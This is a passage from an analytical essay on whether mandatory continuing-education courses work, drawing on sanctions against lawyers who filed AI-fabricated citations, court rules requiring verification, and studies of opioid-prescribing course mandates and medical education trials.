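Publicity may still have had an effect despite the rise in cases, because far more lawyers were using AI by then. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) cites a survey in which nearly 70% of lawyers said they used it for legal research. If AI-assisted briefs multiplied by 50 and cases by only 15, lawyers would have become more careful with each brief. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI, so nobody can calculate the number of cases per brief.

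The timing of AI courses better fits a possible decline in fabricated-citation cases. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Caught Misusing AI Fuel Emerging Legal Education Sector* reported in December 2025 that these courses were proliferating, shortly before cases may have peaked. Teachers and bar leaders told its reporter that the main lesson is often not to rely too much on AI. But models were changing and courts were punishing more lawyers in the same months, so the timing can't show that the courses caused any decline. New Jersey's new credit can't have caused a decline in 2026, because it had not yet begun.

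### Have sanctions deterred lawyers?

Some judges think mild penalties have failed. Liu and colleagues quote a federal court in Indiana, which wrote in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Penalties have since become harsher in some cases. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months. The lawyers had admitted that they did not vet citations from unlicensed brief writers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*. In an Oregon case, fines and fee awards came to $110,204.

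Such penalties are rare and give lawyers only a weak incentive to check citations. Only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment is $3,000. Suppose a lawyer needs five minutes to check each of 30 citations and could bill $250 an hour for other work, so that checking costs $625. If a $3,000 fine were the only consequence, checking would save money on average only if the chance of filing a fake and getting caught exceeded 21%. Damage to the lawyer's reputation and the client's case makes the consequences of a fake much worse than the fine alone, but a lawyer who thinks fakes are unlikely may still skip the check. Liu and colleagues found several lawyers who blamed lack of time for not checking carefully.

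The rise in cases is still weak evidence that sanctions don't deter lawyers. AI use was growing quickly, so lawyers might have filed even more fabricated citations without sanctions. The database also can't record briefs that lawyers checked because they had read about someone else's fine.

Other critics think judges punish too readily. A columnist at Above the Law argues that publicity about AI has made judges quick to sanction misquotations that rarely drew a penalty before ChatGPT, even when the cases are real and the quotations don't mislead anyone about the rulings. Careless citation isn't new, and Liu and colleagues found several errors when they ran their automated checker on briefs that predate these AI tools. If judges now write rulings about mistakes they used to ignore, the database will grow even if lawyers are no more careless. Charlotin doesn't think hallucinations are a major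 problem, given how few cases he has found overall.

A lawyer's conduct after getting caught also affects the penalty. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent US cases involving lawyers. Those who admitted the error promptly faced serious consequences much less often than those who gave misleading explanations, blamed others or repeated the mistake. This may be partly because small errors are easier to admit. But if courts reward candour, they give lawyers a strong reason to admit errors and a somewhat weaker reason to check before filing.

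### Courses as a penalty

Some judges order a course along with a fine, on the assumption that the lawyer did not understand the technology. That assumption doesn't fit well with *Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center*, the case that led to the $4,000 sanction and compulsory course in December 2025. The fake quotations were attributed to depositions, which are sworn interviews before a trial. The client seems to have taken the lead in producing them, but the lawyer had conducted those depositions himself and had the transcripts. Judge Carlton Reeves wrote that simply checking the transcripts would have exposed the quotations as fake.

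The lawyer in *Pauliah* therefore had everything he needed to find the errors, even if he knew nothing about AI. A course might teach him to suspect a document his client had helped to write, but it can't ensure that he checks the transcript when he faces his next deadline.

AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes another case, in which a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI-assisted practice, saying that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse". If the lawyer did know the risks, teaching him about them is an odd remedy. The course could still work as a penalty, since it takes three hours and is embarrassing.

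Some lawyers also take courses without being ordered to. William Becker, a solo practitioner in California, attended a class on AI ethics after a judge questioned his citations. Bloomberg Law reports that the judge acknowledged his effort to educate himself but still imposed a $2,000 sanction for failing to verify the material. The sanction seems right, because attending a class afterwards is evidence of remorse but does not show that he will check his next brief.

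The best evidence on courses as a penalty would be how often lawyers offend again after taking one. The known repeat cases don't provide this, because the reports don't say that any of the lawyers had taken a course between offenses. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite another invented case and then apparently did. Masnick (2026), writing for Techdirt, describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more of them. These lawyers had strong reason to be careful, so a warning is sometimes not enough.

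A comparison of reoffending rates would need many more lawyers than courts have sanctioned so far. If 4% of lawyers who are only fined offend again, and a course would halve that rate, researchers would need about 1,100 lawyers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The whole database had 587 US entries involving lawyers in October, most of which did not end in a professional sanction. Judges also choose whom to send on a course. If they choose lawyers who seem sincere, those lawyers might have done better even without it.

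### How to test the technology credit

Raw counts can't show whether the technology credits work, because a state with more lawyers will have more cases. A better measure is the number of cases per 10,000 active lawyers:

rate = 10,000 × cases in which a lawyer filed the fake ÷ active lawyers

Researchers could then apply difference-in-differences to this rate. They should assign each case to the state that licensed the lawyer, since lawyers from several states may appear in the same federal court. They should also use the date of the filing, because the ruling comes later.

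Florida, North Carolina and New York are poor candidates for this method. They adopted their credit requirements before US courts had caught more than a handful of lawyers citing fabricated cases, so there is almost no earlier data to compare against. Comparing Florida with a state that has no requirement would repeat the main mistake in Schein's comparison of complaint rates. New Jersey is more promising, with well over a year of substantial case numbers before its requirement begins.

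One state may have too few cases to show whether a required course works. At the 2026 pace, US courts would catch lawyers submitting fabricated citations about 460 times in a full year. With roughly 1.3 million active lawyers, that is about 3.5 cases per 10,000. A state with 50,000 active lawyers could expect 18 cases a year, and chance alone could easily move that number up or down by eight. A course that prevented a quarter of the cases would remove only four or five, which is less than that variation. Researchers would need data from several years or from several states that adopted the requirement, and AI models would keep changing in the meantime.

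New Jersey's timetable allows a second comparison. Lawyers in one reporting group must take the one-hour technology credit by December 2027. Those in the other group, whose two-year period ends in December 2026, don't have to take it in that period and have until December 2028. During 2028, everyone in the first group should have taken the hour, but some in the second will not have. Both groups work in the same courts and have access to the same software, so many of the differences between states would not affect the comparison. There would be too few court cases to compare, but researchers could give a few hundred lawyers from each group a brief containing false citations and see how many they catch.

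Researchers could also draw random samples of filings from each state and run an automated checker on them, which would count fakes that courts miss. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of software on 1,300 excerpts, many containing errors they had added. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alerts that were correct, was 55.0%. This implies that only about 41% of its alerts were correct, so a person would have to confirm each one, which is feasible for a research sample.

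### Rules that require the check itself

Some courts now directly require filers to check AI output. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, posted a rule on 20 November 2026 that takes effect in January 2027. Lawyers and self-represented litigants who use AI to prepare a filing must certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation. They must also confirm that the cited decisions support their arguments, according to РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a Russian legal news agency's summary of the rule and of Reuters reporting. If they don't comply, the court can disregard the affected argument, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or impose fines and costs. It can also begin disciplinary proceedings against a lawyer.

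This is the first such rule in a federal appeals court. The Fifth Circuit considered one but dropped it in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. Their objection has some merit, because lawyers already had a duty to check what they file. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, accepted that the duty exists but said the court keeps receiving AI-assisted filings that breach it.

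A certificate has some advantages over a course. Lawyers sign it when they file, whereas they may have taken a course two years earlier. It lists the checks they must make, including whether a case supports the argument, which a search for the case name can't establish. It also covers self-represented litigants, who aren't subject to continuing education rules. A lawyer who signs without checking has made a false statement to the court, which makes it harder to claim an innocent mistake.

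But the court still relies on the lawyer's word, much as New Jersey does when lawyers certify their own coursework. Someone who files 30 unchecked citations may also sign the certification without reading it. Certification will probably help most with lawyers who are willing to check but forget or don't realise how much they need to verify. It will help less with lawyers who are short of time, and may encourage some of them to hide their use of AI, since the rule applies to filings prepared with it.

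Connecticut's judges also require lawyers and self-represented litigants to independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence from generative AI, and threaten sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed a duty to verify that authorities exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing vouch for its citations, quotations and accounts of what courts decided. If these rules take effect at different times, researchers will have the staggered adoption that the technology credits mostly lack. Such rules would also confound a study of the credits, since Florida now has both a credit and a duty to verify.

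Better data would help answer either question. *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations* (2026), from the legal technology newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, describes Oliver Roberts's proposal that courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. Researchers would then no longer depend on what one person can find.

The same newsletter describes a proposal by Shay Elbaum to require anyone who cites an unpublished case to attach a copy. A lawyer would then have to find the case before filing, and the judge could read it without searching. Attaching a case doesn't guarantee that the lawyer has read it, and the copy itself may be fake. When the court in *Mata* asked about the missing cases, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

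## Compulsory pain-management courses for US doctors

Opioid prescribing provides a useful natural experiment on education mandates. Most US states have required doctors to take courses relevant to it, and pharmacies record the drug, dose and number of days for each prescription. Researchers can therefore measure doctors' decisions directly, whereas with lawyers they have to rely on complaints or wait for a judge to notice a mistake. The states also acted at different times. At the end of 2010, three required all or most doctors to study controlled drugs, pain management or addiction, and ten years later 42 did.

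Most of the courses are short. Duensing, Twillman and colleagues surveyed the rules for eight kinds of prescriber in *An Examination of State and Federal Opioid Analgesic and Continuing Education Policies* (2020). Excluding those for nurses, nearly three-quarters of the requirements were for 3.5 hours or less per renewal period. Kentucky requires 4.5 hours every three years, according to the American College of Emergency Physicians. California requires 12 hours once, either on pain and the care of dying patients or on treating opioid addiction, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards. Most licensing boards could not tell Duensing and colleagues how many of their licensees had to take the courses, so the boards could not evaluate their own mandates.

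The effects of course mandates are hard to isolate, mainly because states were adopting many other opioid policies at the same time. Duensing and colleagues counted 527 new state and federal policies on opioid prescribing between 2016 and 2018. A study of course mandates alone may attribute the effects of other rules to them, so the most useful studies estimate the effects of several policies together.

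### A rise in high-dose prescribing

*High-Dose Opioid Prescribing in Individuals with Acute Pain* (Bradford, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used insurance claims from 2,425,643 people aged 12 to 64 who received opioids for acute pain between 2007 and 2019. It used a county-level difference-in-differences analysis to separate the effects of four policies. These were compulsory courses on treating pain, regulation of pain clinics, limits on the length of a first prescription, and prescription drug monitoring programmes, which are state databases of the controlled drugs each patient has received. About 7.5% of treatment episodes were high-dose, meaning that they included a prescription equivalent to more than 90 mg of morphine a day.

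| Policy | All opioid episodes | High-dose episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory courses on pain | No significant change | 50–75% increase after about 18 months |
| Pain-clinic regulation | No significant change | 50% fall from the fifth quarter |
| Limits on first prescriptions | Increase | 25% fall at first, larger later |
| Prescription databases | No significant change | No evidence of a change |

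Course mandates were associated with more episodes that included a high dose, presumably the opposite of what most legislators wanted. On average, 75 episodes in 1,000 included a high dose, and an increase of 50% to 75% would bring that to between 113 and 131. The estimate is imprecise: the 95% confidence interval in the twelfth quarter after the mandate runs from 41% to 111%. Even 41% is a very large effect for a few hours of teaching, which is a reason to look for other causes.

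### Possible explanations

States with a growing opioid problem had more reason to require courses, and prescribing there might have got worse anyway. Bradford and colleagues tracked counties quarter by quarter around the date of each policy, which makes it easier to spot a problem that predates the mandate. The timing also makes this explanation less likely, because the increase appeared only after a year and a half, and a problem that prompted the mandate should have shown up earlier. Doctors often have two years or more to complete their hours, so we would expect a delay if the courses had an effect, but the delay also leaves more time for something else to affect prescribing.

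The method can separate the effect of a course mandate from that of a duration limit the same state adopted a year later, but not from the effects of the hundreds of policies outside the model. High-dose prescribing was also falling in most of the country. Lyu, Guy and colleagues (2023), in *State-to-State Variation in Opioid Dispensing Changes*, found that the decline accelerated after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued a guideline in 2016, and that the size of the acceleration varied widely between states.

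A relative increase could therefore mean a slower fall. Suppose high-dose episodes fell from 100 to 50 in counties without a mandate and from 100 to 80 in counties with one. The counties with a mandate would have 60% more episodes than expected, even though the number had fallen in both groups. If states with mandates were slower to follow the guideline for some other reason, the slower fall would look like an effect of the courses.

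The courses may also have encouraged prescribing, because teaching doctors to treat pain is different from teaching them to avoid opioids. Duensing and colleagues recall that Congress began a "Decade on Pain Control and Research" in 2001, when it worried that doctors were leaving pain untreated. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) later outline for opioid courses still included how to start these drugs and adjust the dose. A doctor who learns how to raise a dose safely may be more willing to raise it. County-level claims data can't test this idea, because they don't show which doctors took a course or what it taught.

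A mandate could also change who prescribes, as it changed who worked as a real estate agent. In December 2022 Congress required eight hours of training for anyone registered to prescribe controlled drugs. Steven Feldman (2023), a dermatologist who rarely prescribes them, wrote in *Opioid Continuing Medical Education Requirements* that giving up his registration would be easier than taking the course. If occasional prescribers stop, their patients may move to doctors who are more comfortable with high doses. But most state mandates apply to doctors whether or not they prescribe opioids, so a change in who prescribes probably explains little of the increase.

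Bradford and colleagues also examined other signs of risky prescribing and found no consistent effect from any policy. If the courses had made doctors generally less careful, some of those measures should have worsened as well. The study gives strong reason to doubt that the mandates reduced high-dose prescribing, and weaker reason to think they increased it.

### Older patients after surgery

Course mandates look somewhat better in *A Longitudinal Multivariable Analysis* (Priest, Merlin and colleagues, 2024). The study used claims from 2006 to 2018 for surgical patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The mandates did not affect whether patients received opioids, but patients who did receive them got fewer days' supply in the years after a mandate.

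The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. A doctor who prescribes 100 mg a day for six days instead of 60 mg a day for ten supplies the same total amount, but the prescription is shorter and counts as high-dose. The patients in the two studies also differed in age and in why they were in pain.

The Medicare results are also harder to attribute to the policies because legal limits on the number of days prescribed were associated with lower daily doses, but apparently not with fewer days. A law that caps days should affect days first, so something besides the policies may have caused these patterns. Priest and colleagues describe the effects as relatively modest and suggest that broader trends in society may explain the changes in prescribing.

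### Treatment for addiction

If courses make doctors more comfortable with the drugs taught, the courses should do the most good with drugs that doctors prescribe too rarely. Buprenorphine, an opioid that treats opioid addiction and reduces fatal overdoses, is one such drug. Fewer than a third of people with opioid addiction receive it or a similar medicine, and doctors often say they don't know enough to prescribe it.

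Stein, Saloner and colleagues (2023) used pharmacy records from 2006 to 2018 to count the months that patients spent in buprenorphine treatment (*Association of Selected State Policies and Requirements for Buprenorphine Treatment*). After a state required doctors to study substance misuse, treatment rose by 7 months per 1,000 residents in the first year and by 11.4 in the fifth, compared with what the researchers would otherwise have expected. Rules requiring extra training for buprenorphine prescribers were associated with even larger increases, while mandates to check a prescription database were not associated with treatment. Stein and colleagues suggest that compulsory courses reach doctors who would never have chosen to study addiction, which is the best argument for making the courses compulsory.

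These estimates seem too large for courses alone to explain. The first-year increase is more than 60% of the national average over the whole period, which was about 11 months per 1,000 residents. Treatment also began to rise in the 12 months before the mandates took effect. Stein and colleagues treated this as anticipation and measured the change from an earlier month. Some doctors may well have taken the course early, but a state about to require addiction courses may also be expanding clinics or paying for more treatment, which would produce the same pattern.

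Schuler, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *High-volume buprenorphine prescribers*, studied about 109,000 clinicians and found no significant link between course mandates and the share who treated at least 30 patients a month. They suggest the extra treatment may have come from doctors with only a few patients, who tend to be less confident about addiction.

That can't be the whole explanation. In 2018, the top 17% of prescribers supplied over 80% of the drug. Everyone else supplied less than 20%, or less than about 4.6 months per 1,000 residents at that year's national average of 22.8. Stein and colleagues estimated a fifth-year increase more than twice that size. Either busy prescribers also treated more patients, which could happen without changing their share of all prescribers, or the estimate is too high.

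### Promised and measured change

In *Impact of the extended-release/long-acting opioid analgesics risk evaluation and mitigation strategy*, Secrest, Phillips and colleagues (2023) matched one course provider's attendance records to pharmacy data. This let them see what happened to the doctors who took a course, which state-wide studies can't show. They compared what 24,428 prescribers did in the year before the course and the year after. The courses were part of a safety programme that the FDA approved in 2012, and the makers of long-acting opioids paid for them. Attendance was voluntary, and a live session lasted 3.5 to 4 hours on average.

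Some long-acting opioids are meant only for patients who already tolerate high doses, and the course material explained how to identify these patients. Before the course, 65.9% of the patients who received these drugs from the prescribers did not meet the FDA's definition of tolerance, compared with 65.2% afterwards. The share of long-acting opioid patients who also took benzodiazepines, sedatives that make an overdose more likely, fell from 18.2% to 17.3%. Secrest and colleagues judged none of the changes large enough to matter clinically.

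The study had no comparison group, but that makes the lack of improvement more convincing. Opioid prescribing was becoming more cautious across the country, so a before-and-after comparison should have made the course look better than it was. Opioid makers funded the study, and three of its authors worked for companies that sell the drugs, but the result does not favor the courses those companies paid for.

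The percentages may not reflect some changes in prescribing. Prescribers who had written no long-acting prescriptions in the year before the course gave the restricted drugs to 900 patients without tolerance in the year after it. When the researchers excluded these prescribers and adjusted for how much the others prescribed, the share of unsuitable patients fell by 2.8 points, which is still small. The total number of patients receiving the restricted drugs also fell, from 15,451 to 13,725. If the course persuaded some doctors to stop prescribing these drugs to suitable and unsuitable patients alike, the percentages would not show it.

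Surveys of the same programme found more positive results. Secrest and colleagues cite research in which prescribers knew more two months after a course, and other research in which they commonly reported changing their practice. Doctors could learn more and report such changes even if their prescriptions hardly changed. The volunteers may also have already known the risks and had the least to gain.

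Kentucky's evaluation of its compulsory training relied heavily on participants' promises to change their practice. Chahal and Northrip (2019), who reported the results in *TACKLING THE OPIOID EPIDEMIC*, worked for the course provider, which trained 8,893 people between 2012 and 2017. More than 6,000 of them, about two-thirds, committed to some change. Chahal and Northrip credit these commitments with an increase in buprenorphine prescriptions and in requests for patients' prescription records, and the training with a fall in opioid prescriptions.

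Their evidence doesn't support that conclusion. They report no comparison with untrained doctors or with other states, and the 2012 law that required the training also regulated how doctors prescribed controlled drugs. Those rules could have changed prescribing even if the doctors had learned nothing from the course. A better evaluation would compare doctors who made a commitment with doctors who had not yet taken the course, using prescriptions from the same months. The state already collects prescription records, so this would mostly require permission to link them to attendance records.

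Doctors who score higher on an examination do seem to prescribe differently. *Clinical Knowledge and Trends in Physicians' Prescribing of Opioids* compared doctors' scores on a specialty board examination with how they treated older patients with new back pain. Between 2015 and 2017, the share of first visits at which doctors prescribed opioids was 4.6 percentage points lower in the top-scoring quarter than in the bottom quarter, or about 20% lower in relative terms. There was no such gap in 2009–2011, before guidelines became more cautious. The more knowledgeable doctors may have followed the new evidence sooner, but they may also have worked in better clinics. The result also doesn't show that a course can turn low scorers into high scorers.

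### Rules that limit the decision

The policies that reduced high-dose prescribing in Bradford and colleagues' study restricted what doctors or clinics could do. Other research supports duration limits, although their effects are moderate. John Cramer and colleagues studied limits of three, five or seven days that 23 states introduced between 2016 and 2018, according to Healio's *Opioid prescription laws provide ‘significant but limited outcome’*. They linked the limits to 1.7 fewer days of opioids per Medicare enrollee, MDedge reports.

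Doctors can comply with these limits and still prescribe a lot. *Association of State Opioid Duration Limits With Postoperative Opioid Prescribing* gives the example of a seven-day hydrocodone prescription, which can contain 42 to 84 tablets. In 2019, the University of Michigan IHPI, a health policy institute, examined 30 states and found that only eight also limited the dose. Shorter prescriptions may not always help patients. The FDA noted that no studies had assessed outcomes such as suicidal thoughts, although it had heard anecdotal evidence of such harms at public meetings.

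A mandate to check a prescription database constrains doctors less. They have to look up the patient's record, where they might find opioids from another doctor or a benzodiazepine, but they can still prescribe what they like. *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events* (Constantin, Waljee and colleagues, 2025) used data on 597,455 operations on Medicare patients to compare 21 states that introduced such mandates in 2017 or 2018 with ten that had none. The mandates had no detectable effect on how many patients received opioids, on the size of prescriptions or on a combined measure of overdoses, emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths.

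In the five states with the strictest mandates, the share of prescriptions for more than seven days fell by 3 percentage points. This was one of many comparisons, and the main analysis showed signs that trends in prescription length already differed before the mandates. Constantin and colleagues suggest that surgeons may not use the databases much because they see little risk that their patients are collecting opioids from several doctors.

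Other studies of database mandates have produced conflicting results. Neumark and Savych found that the mandates helped reduce opioid use among injured workers. But RAND, a research organisation, reports that mandates that appeared effective when considered alone no longer did once its researchers accounted for other policies. The same analysis found stronger evidence that pain-clinic rules had an effect.

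Even those rules have had mixed results. McGinty and colleagues compared 13 states with control states for two years before and after a new law, according to Patient Care (2022). They found that prescribing caps, pain-clinic laws and database mandates all had little effect. One explanation they gave, according to Dermatology Times, is that many laws let doctors override the limits using their professional judgment.

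Database mandates may also have discouraged doctors from treating addiction. Schuler and colleagues found that the share of buprenorphine prescribers with at least 30 patients was 4.1 percentage points lower in the third year after a mandate. Legislators wanted doctors to be more careful with painkillers, but the mandates also increased scrutiny of buprenorphine, which treats addiction and prevents overdoses.

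Constraints on the decision still have a better record than courses, and the two can work together. *Impact evaluation of a brief online training module* studied a short Maryland course on using the state's database. Afterwards, doctors who rarely prescribed opioids made a median of two more searches a month, and those with less than 20 years in practice made four more. Some of those who benefited had enrolled at least six months after the state made searches compulsory, so the rule alone had apparently not been enough. The sample was small, and more searches don't necessarily lead to better prescriptions. But the course taught one specific action that researchers could count, something few of the compulsory pain courses seem to have done.

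### From prescribing to checking AI output

Prescribing is a choice of treatment, whereas checking AI output means finding errors. A doctor who prescribes a high dose knows the dose and can choose to lower it, but a lawyer who misses a false quotation doesn't know it is there. Even if a course reliably changed prescribing, that would be little evidence that teaching can make people better at finding errors. The weak results for opioid courses may also reflect pressures that a reviewer of AI output doesn't face, such as a patient in pain asking for more opioids.

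The opioid evidence is more relevant to whether professionals check AI output at all, because checking, like prescribing, is a choice made repeatedly under time pressure. A lawyer may leave a course intending to verify every citation and then stop within weeks, so regulators shouldn't accept that intention as evidence that the course worked.

Bradford and colleagues' result also suggests a risk with AI courses that teach people both how to use the software and how it fails. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 AI outputs a month, of which 10 are wrong, and catches 60% of the errors, so four get through. If a course raises the share of errors the doctor catches to 70% but also makes them confident enough to use AI twice as often, six get through. The doctor supervises better, but patients face more AI errors. Whether patients are worse off overall depends on how many mistakes the doctor would have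 made without AI.

Court rules that make lawyers verify citations resemble database mandates, since both require a professional to look something up. But a surgeon who finds an earlier opioid prescription may have good reason to prescribe anyway, while a lawyer who finds that a case doesn't exist has to remove it. Verification rules could therefore work where database mandates failed, at least for invented cases. They are harder to enforce, though, because a state database can record each search, while a court usually has only the lawyer's word that the citations were checked.

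Opioid researchers have records of nearly every retail prescription and still disagree about what the mandates did. Nobody keeps a comparable record of the AI output that professionals accept, so an AI course mandate will be harder to evaluate. A regulator could avoid much of the problem by phasing in the requirement and choosing by lottery which licence-holders take the course first. Researchers could then test both groups before the second group's deadline, and a state's reasons for adopting the mandate when it did wouldn't bias the comparison.

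## Trials of which medical courses change practice

Researchers have tested medical courses in hundreds of randomised trials, which is one reason Sirota presented medicine to lawyers as a model. Because researchers assign the teaching at random, these trials avoid the main difficulty in judging the opioid mandates.

### The average effect of a course

The most thorough summary is *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2021), a systematic review from Cochrane. Forsetlund and colleagues gathered 215 trials with more than 28,000 health professionals, most of them doctors, to find out how often professionals who attended courses, seminars or workshops then did what the teaching recommended.

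Compared with no teaching, courses raised the share of decisions that followed the recommended practice by an average of 6.79 percentage points, with a median of 4 points. If doctors ordered a recommended test for 50 of every 100 patients who needed it, the average gain would raise that number to about 57, and the median gain would raise it to 54.

Results varied a lot between courses. A quarter of the comparisons found a gain of 0.29 points or less, and another quarter found 13 points or more, about twice the average. The 95% confidence interval for the average is narrow (6.62 to 6.97), but it gives a regulator little indication of how much any one new course will achieve.

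A patient's health depends on much besides the doctor's decisions, and patients benefited less than the change in practice might suggest. Their outcomes improved by 3.3 percentage points on average but by only 0.1 percentage points at the median, or one patient in 1,000.

Forsetlund and colleagues rated the certainty of both results as moderate. According to a summary in Sykepleien, a Norwegian nursing journal, they lowered the rating because most of the trials had an unclear risk of bias. Their main analysis excluded trials with a high risk of bias, which tended to report larger effects. They think more trials comparing courses with no teaching are unlikely to change the answer. The modest average gain is probably the best-supported finding on continuing education in any profession.

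### Which courses do better

It is much less clear what makes a good course. Forsetlund and colleagues examined 22 features that might explain why some courses did better than others. Effects tended to be larger when meetings were short and well attended, when a respected colleague taught them, and when participants took material home. They were also larger when few professionals already followed the recommendation, when the behaviour was simple, and when the aim was to increase it rather than reduce it.

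The last of these may partly explain the weak results of the opioid courses, many of which asked doctors to prescribe less. Other research suggests habits are hard to stop. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* reviewed attempts to reduce care that does patients little good. In four trials that combined teaching with decision support, the odds of such care fell by an estimated 23%, but the confidence interval ran from a 66% fall to a 77% rise.

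A course may be able to get professionals to check AI output, because checking adds a step to their work. It may have more effect on looking up a case name, which is simple, than on the more complex task of judging whether the case supports the argument.

Cervero and Gaines (2015), in *The Impact of CME on Physician Performance and Patient Health Outcomes*, synthesised eight systematic reviews published since 2003. They agree with the Cochrane review by Forsetlund and colleagues that courses improve doctors' performance more reliably than patients' health. But they concluded that longer and more interactive courses work better, while the Cochrane review linked larger effects to shorter meetings and to lectures. The ACCME, which accredits US medical course providers, commissioned and paid for their report, *Effectiveness of Continuing Medical Education*. The ACCME has an interest in a finding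 that courses work, but no obvious interest in whether they are interactive.

Neither side has good evidence on this point, because both compare courses that differed in many ways at once. A lecture that tells doctors to order one test may do better than a workshop on difficult conversations because ordering a test is easier. With 22 features to examine, one or two links could also appear by chance. Forsetlund and colleagues could not draw any conclusion from the direct comparisons of interactive courses with lectures, which were too few and too weak, and called for more trials of this kind.

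The National Academies' *Redesigning Continuing Education in the Health Professions* (2010) criticised medical education for delivering 76% of its teaching hours through lectures and conferences. That criticism looks weaker now, but the trials also don't support rewarding longer courses, which most mandates do by counting hours.

### Feedback on a doctor's own work

An alternative to teaching is audit and feedback, in which someone measures how a doctor has been practising and shows the doctor the results. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026), by Ivers and colleagues, covers 292 randomised trials. The gains are close to those from courses:

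| Gain in recommended practice (percentage points) | Courses | Audit and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Median | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Middle half of results | 0.3 to 13.0 | 0.0 to 8.6 |

The two reviews cover different trials and different behaviours, so the table doesn't show that teaching is better than feedback. The methods also overlap. More than half of the groups in the audit trials also received some teaching, and courses that included feedback tended to do better than those without it.

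How the feedback is given seems to matter. Ivers and colleagues found larger effects when doctors saw their own figures instead of their team's, when the figures came with a comparison to top performers, and when doctors got a specific plan for improving. Feedback also had a larger effect when it came from a colleague they already knew than from a stranger. Surprisingly, repeating the feedback was associated with smaller effects, perhaps because organisers repeat it where the problem is hard to fix.

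A law firm could do something similar by sampling each lawyer's recent briefs, counting the faulty citations and comparing the number with the best results in the firm, but hours-based requirements give it no reason to.

### Why testing and spacing help

People forget most of what they hear once. In *Advances in the Cognitive Science and Their Implications for ABFM Knowledge Assessment*, Newton, Baxley and colleagues argue that tests slow the forgetting, because recalling a fact strengthens the memory of it. The test has to be hard enough to take some effort, and people learn most if they find out immediately why their answer was wrong. Newton and colleagues work for the American Board of Family Medicine (ABFM), which certifies family doctors and runs such tests, so they may have a stake in this conclusion. But a very large trial supports their view that it helps to space repeated questions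 over time.

*The Effect of Spaced Repetition on Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2024) randomised 26,258 family doctors and trainees who were answering the board's quarterly questions. Some saw six of their earlier questions again, once or twice, over the following quarters. The software prioritised questions they had answered confidently but wrongly. Participants who saw repeated questions later got 58.0% of the chosen questions right, compared with 43.2% in the control group.

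More than a year after the repetitions ended, all the doctors answered reworded versions of their questions. The repetition groups got 58.3% right and the control group 52.4%, or about one extra correct answer in 17. Doctors who had seen the questions twice did better than those who had seen them once. The benefit lasted, but it shrank when the wording changed. That is a concern for training on AI errors, since a reviewer rarely meets the same error twice. The trial also didn't measure what doctors did with patients.

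Doctors may also learn more when the material matters to them. Cervero and Gaines found better results for courses on outcomes that doctors considered important. Doctors also seem to do better when their results have consequences. Newton and colleagues report that doctors answered about 10% more questions correctly on a test that counted towards certification than on a similar one that didn't, though some may just have spent longer looking up the answers.

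### QuizTime

QuizTime, a programme developed at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, combines these ideas. In the version for opioid prescribing, clinicians received a multiple-choice question by text or email every weekday for 20 days. They had 24 hours to answer and then saw the correct answer with an explanation. Emergency doctors had checked that the questions were relevant to their work, and clinicians earned an hour of CME credit for every four answers.

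*Impact of an Asynchronous Spaced Education Learning Intervention on Emergency Medicine Clinician Opioid Prescribing* (Barrett, McEvoy and colleagues, 2021) compared 45 of the hospital's emergency clinicians who enrolled in the course with 11 who did not. The table's first period is the 17 months from November 2016, and its second is the two years from July 2018.

| Opioid prescriptions per 100 patients discharged | Before | After | Change |
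|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 9.7 | 5.4 | −4.3 |
| Did not enrol | 9.4 | 7.0 | −2.4 |
| Difference | | | −1.9 |

If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the course prevented about two prescriptions per 100 patients, which would be a good result from 20 questions. But the clinicians chose whether to take the course, and those who already wanted to prescribe fewer opioids may have been more likely to enrol. A Tennessee law with new requirements for opioid prescriptions also took effect in July 2018. It applied to both groups, but clinicians who already wanted to prescribe less may have responded to it more.

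Barrett and colleagues also calculated the prescribing rates without counting how many patients each clinician saw. They assumed that the 80% of clinicians who enrolled saw 80% of the patients in both periods. If that share had dropped to 75% in the second period, prescribing would have fallen by 3.9 per 100 in both groups, and the apparent effect of the course would disappear. The 11 clinicians who didn't enrol would have had to see about a quarter more patients than the calculation assumed. That is a big change, but not impossible for such a small group over two years that included the start of the pandemic.

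The course also taught clinicians to use the lowest effective dose for the shortest time, but this teaching had no visible effect. The median amount of opioid per prescription fell from the equivalent of 68 mg of morphine to 60 mg, and it fell equally in both groups and before the course began. The drop followed the hospital's switch in November 2017 to new record software with different default settings for opioid orders, so the software may have changed doses more than the teaching did.

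### Do doctors know what they need to learn?

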